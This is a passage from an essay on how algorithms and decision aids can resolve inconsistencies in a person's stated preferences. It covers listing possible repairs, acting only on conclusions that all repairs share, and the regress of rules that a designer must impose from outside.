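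The adviser could ask the person which of the two they would rather follow. This may work once, but people soon face questions on which they have no opinion. Few have considered whether distrust of money should count for more than trust in strong feelings, and a view they form on the spot is a constructed preference.

Working from the top down doesn't solve the problem, because a person's highest-level preferences may be the ones they have considered least. An offhand general remark could overrule dozens of firm judgements about particular cases. The person might well object, "Don't let my theories about myself overrule the things I care about." But that is a higher-order preference too. The algorithm must either ignore it, though it is the kind of preference that is supposed to have the most authority, or obey it and let a general view the person holds about themselves overrule their other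 preferences, which is what they objected to.

The person may also not want a utility function. Armstrong wants to produce one because it is easier to apply to new situations and less likely to change if an AI system improves itself, which are sensible reasons for an engineer. A commenter on his *A theory of human values* had some doubt about extracting a utility function from people who have no higher-order preference for having one.

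### Listing the possible repairs

Designers of decision aids have a more direct method. In Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues' *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (2003), people build a model of their values by stating how much something matters or what result the model should give. A program turns each statement into a constraint on the model's settings. If no settings satisfy all the constraints, the program looks for sets of statements the person could withdraw.

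One way to find them is this:

1. Find the smallest set of statements whose withdrawal makes the rest consistent.
2. Record it, and exclude any later set that contains all of it.
3. Repeat until no other set works.
4. Show the person the recorded sets and ask which one they want to withdraw.

For the job-seeker's cycle, the program lists three repairs, each withdrawing one comparison. Now suppose they add a fourth statement, that living near their parents matters at least as much as having free evenings. If each job is good in only one respect, this contradicts their preference for C over A. The new list is:

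- Withdraw C over A.
- Withdraw A over B and the new statement.
- Withdraw B over C and the new statement.

A program that showed only the smallest set would now offer one option, giving up the preference for C over A. But that could be the preference that the rest of the job-seeker's life supports most. Choosing the smallest set is also less neutral than it looks, because the number of statements on each side depends partly on which questions the adviser asked.

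Full lists can also become very long. Ten separate cycles of three comparisons have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible repairs. Showing the person one cycle at a time and asking which comparison to withdraw takes only ten questions. When conflicts overlap, this method never needs more questions than there are statements to withdraw, but the person can end up withdrawing more than necessary. In the example with four statements, the job-seeker might first see the cycle and give up A over B, then see the direct contradiction and give up C over A. The second withdrawal would have been enough on its own, so the program should check whether it can restore the first.

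Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, extended the approach to people who sort options into ordered categories. A person can relax a judgement instead of withdrawing it, for example by changing "job A is excellent" to "job A is good or excellent". They can also say how confident they are in each judgement, and the program uses this to suggest repairs they are more likely to accept. This brings in more of the person's standpoint, but the designer still has to decide how two doubtful judgements compare with a single firm one.

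Many systems offer no list, and users can correct them only by changing their own behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start on something and whose impulsive side decides when to stop. The algorithm recommends whatever holds people's attention longest. Suppose someone at work wants calm music, which they play for 10 minutes at a time, but a favourite singer distracts them for 30. Even if they always accept the calm music, they have to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time before recommending calm music holds their attention longer on average.

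Refusing content means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that a small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. But the model assumes that the user's deliberate side represents their true interests, and Infante and colleagues would dispute that.

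Even with a short and fair list, the job-seeker may find no reason to prefer any of the three repairs and pick one anyway. Philosophical Disquisitions explains that Street allows for such "radical choices", which a person makes for no reason and which may be the only way out of a dilemma. Nobody has imposed the resulting ranking on the job-seeker, but they were not committed to it before they picked.

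### Acting only on what the repairs share

If nobody can justify choosing one repair, an algorithm can return all of them, which Haret and Wallner call irresolute revision. For the streaming service, it returns both lists that keep one of the user's original comparisons. An algorithm can then act on what the lists share, which is only that the comedy ranks above the arthouse film. This loses some information, because the biopic comes first in one list and last in the other, but the shared comparison also allows it to come in the middle.

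Dias, Mousseau and colleagues, in *An aggregation/disaggregation approach to obtain robust conclusions with ELECTRE TRI*, take a similar approach to sorting options into categories. Their method is for people who aren't sure how to set the model's many parameters. It looks for conclusions that hold under every setting compatible with what they have said, instead of choosing one setting. A job might come out as "good or excellent" under all of them, which could be enough to put it on a shortlist.

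How much the repairs share depends on which ones the designer admits:

| Admitted repairs | Rankings | Shared conclusions about A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Any that reverse one comparison | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B | None |
| Those that also keep A over B | A, B, C; C, A, B | A beats B |
| The one that reverses the least strength | A, B, C | The full ranking |
| The one that reverses the least supported comparison | C, A, B | The full ranking |

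The second row may be the most useful for the job-seeker. Their preference for A over B is the strongest of the three and has some support from the rest of their life, so there is little reason to reverse it. They can turn down job B without deciding whether feeling or support matters more in the other two comparisons. But they need a reason to rule out the ranking B, C, A. If that ranking is admitted, the possible rankings no longer share any conclusions.

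Doing nothing also has consequences. If all three offers expire on Friday and the algorithm recommends nothing, the job-seeker could lose them all. They probably prefer any of the jobs to unemployment, so every repair supports taking one of them, and they can pick whichever they like. A system that acts for someone without asking needs a default for such cases, which its designer has to choose.

### Does some rule always come from outside?

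All these designs apply a rule to what they take from the person. The job-seeker may never have agreed that less entrenched judgements should give way, or that higher-order preferences outrank ordinary ones. The designer could ask them to approve the rule. But that would rely on a second rule, that a person's approval settles how to repair their preferences, and asking them to approve the second would rely on a third. The comment on Armstrong's theory suggests that at some point "one has to hand off control" to a framework or procedure specified in advance.

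Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in logic in 1895. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades it to accept, as an extra premise, that the conclusion follows from the original premises. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, and adding more premises makes no difference. Many philosophers conclude that to reason at all, people must follow some rules directly, without first accepting them as further beliefs.

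A constructivist can make the same reply about values. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Street answers the charge of circularity by saying that her standards of scrutiny describe what making a judgement about reasons involves. One such standard is the rule against claiming conclusive reason to pursue an end while knowingly denying any reason to take the only means to it. This rule applies without anyone's approval, and no modeller chose it.

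This is the best reply to the regress, but it works only for rules that are part of valuing. The rule that higher-order preferences take priority is not part of valuing, because people who trust their particular judgements more than their general theories still value things. The rule that a repair should withdraw as few statements as possible is not part of valuing either. Greif's Joe raises the same problem for the rule that the deeper judgement takes priority, since he reasons from his wish to smoke to the conclusion that he needn't live so long.

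A defender of entrenchment could reply that holding something deeply just means being disposed to give up other things for it. The rule would then be part of the meaning of "deeply held". But on this definition, whatever Joe gives up was the less entrenched attitude, so he can never give up the wrong one. If entrenchment instead depends on how well supported an attitude is, Joe can make a mistake, but, as before, he might reject the rule that the better-supported attitude should stay.

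Letting the person choose from a list of possible revisions is better than letting the algorithm choose. It is hard to see how someone could value things if they could never settle a conflict among their own values. This supports letting the person make the final choice, but it doesn't support the designer's selection of options. The person may also reject that choice the next day, and nothing about valuing determines which day's answer counts.

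The reply is most convincing for conclusions that every repair shares. For example, every repair ranks job D last, because D scored lower than A, B and C on everything the job-seeker cared about. This conclusion doesn't depend on transitivity, or on the job-seeker having compared D with anything. But it only gives them a reason to turn down D, which they would probably have done without an algorithm.
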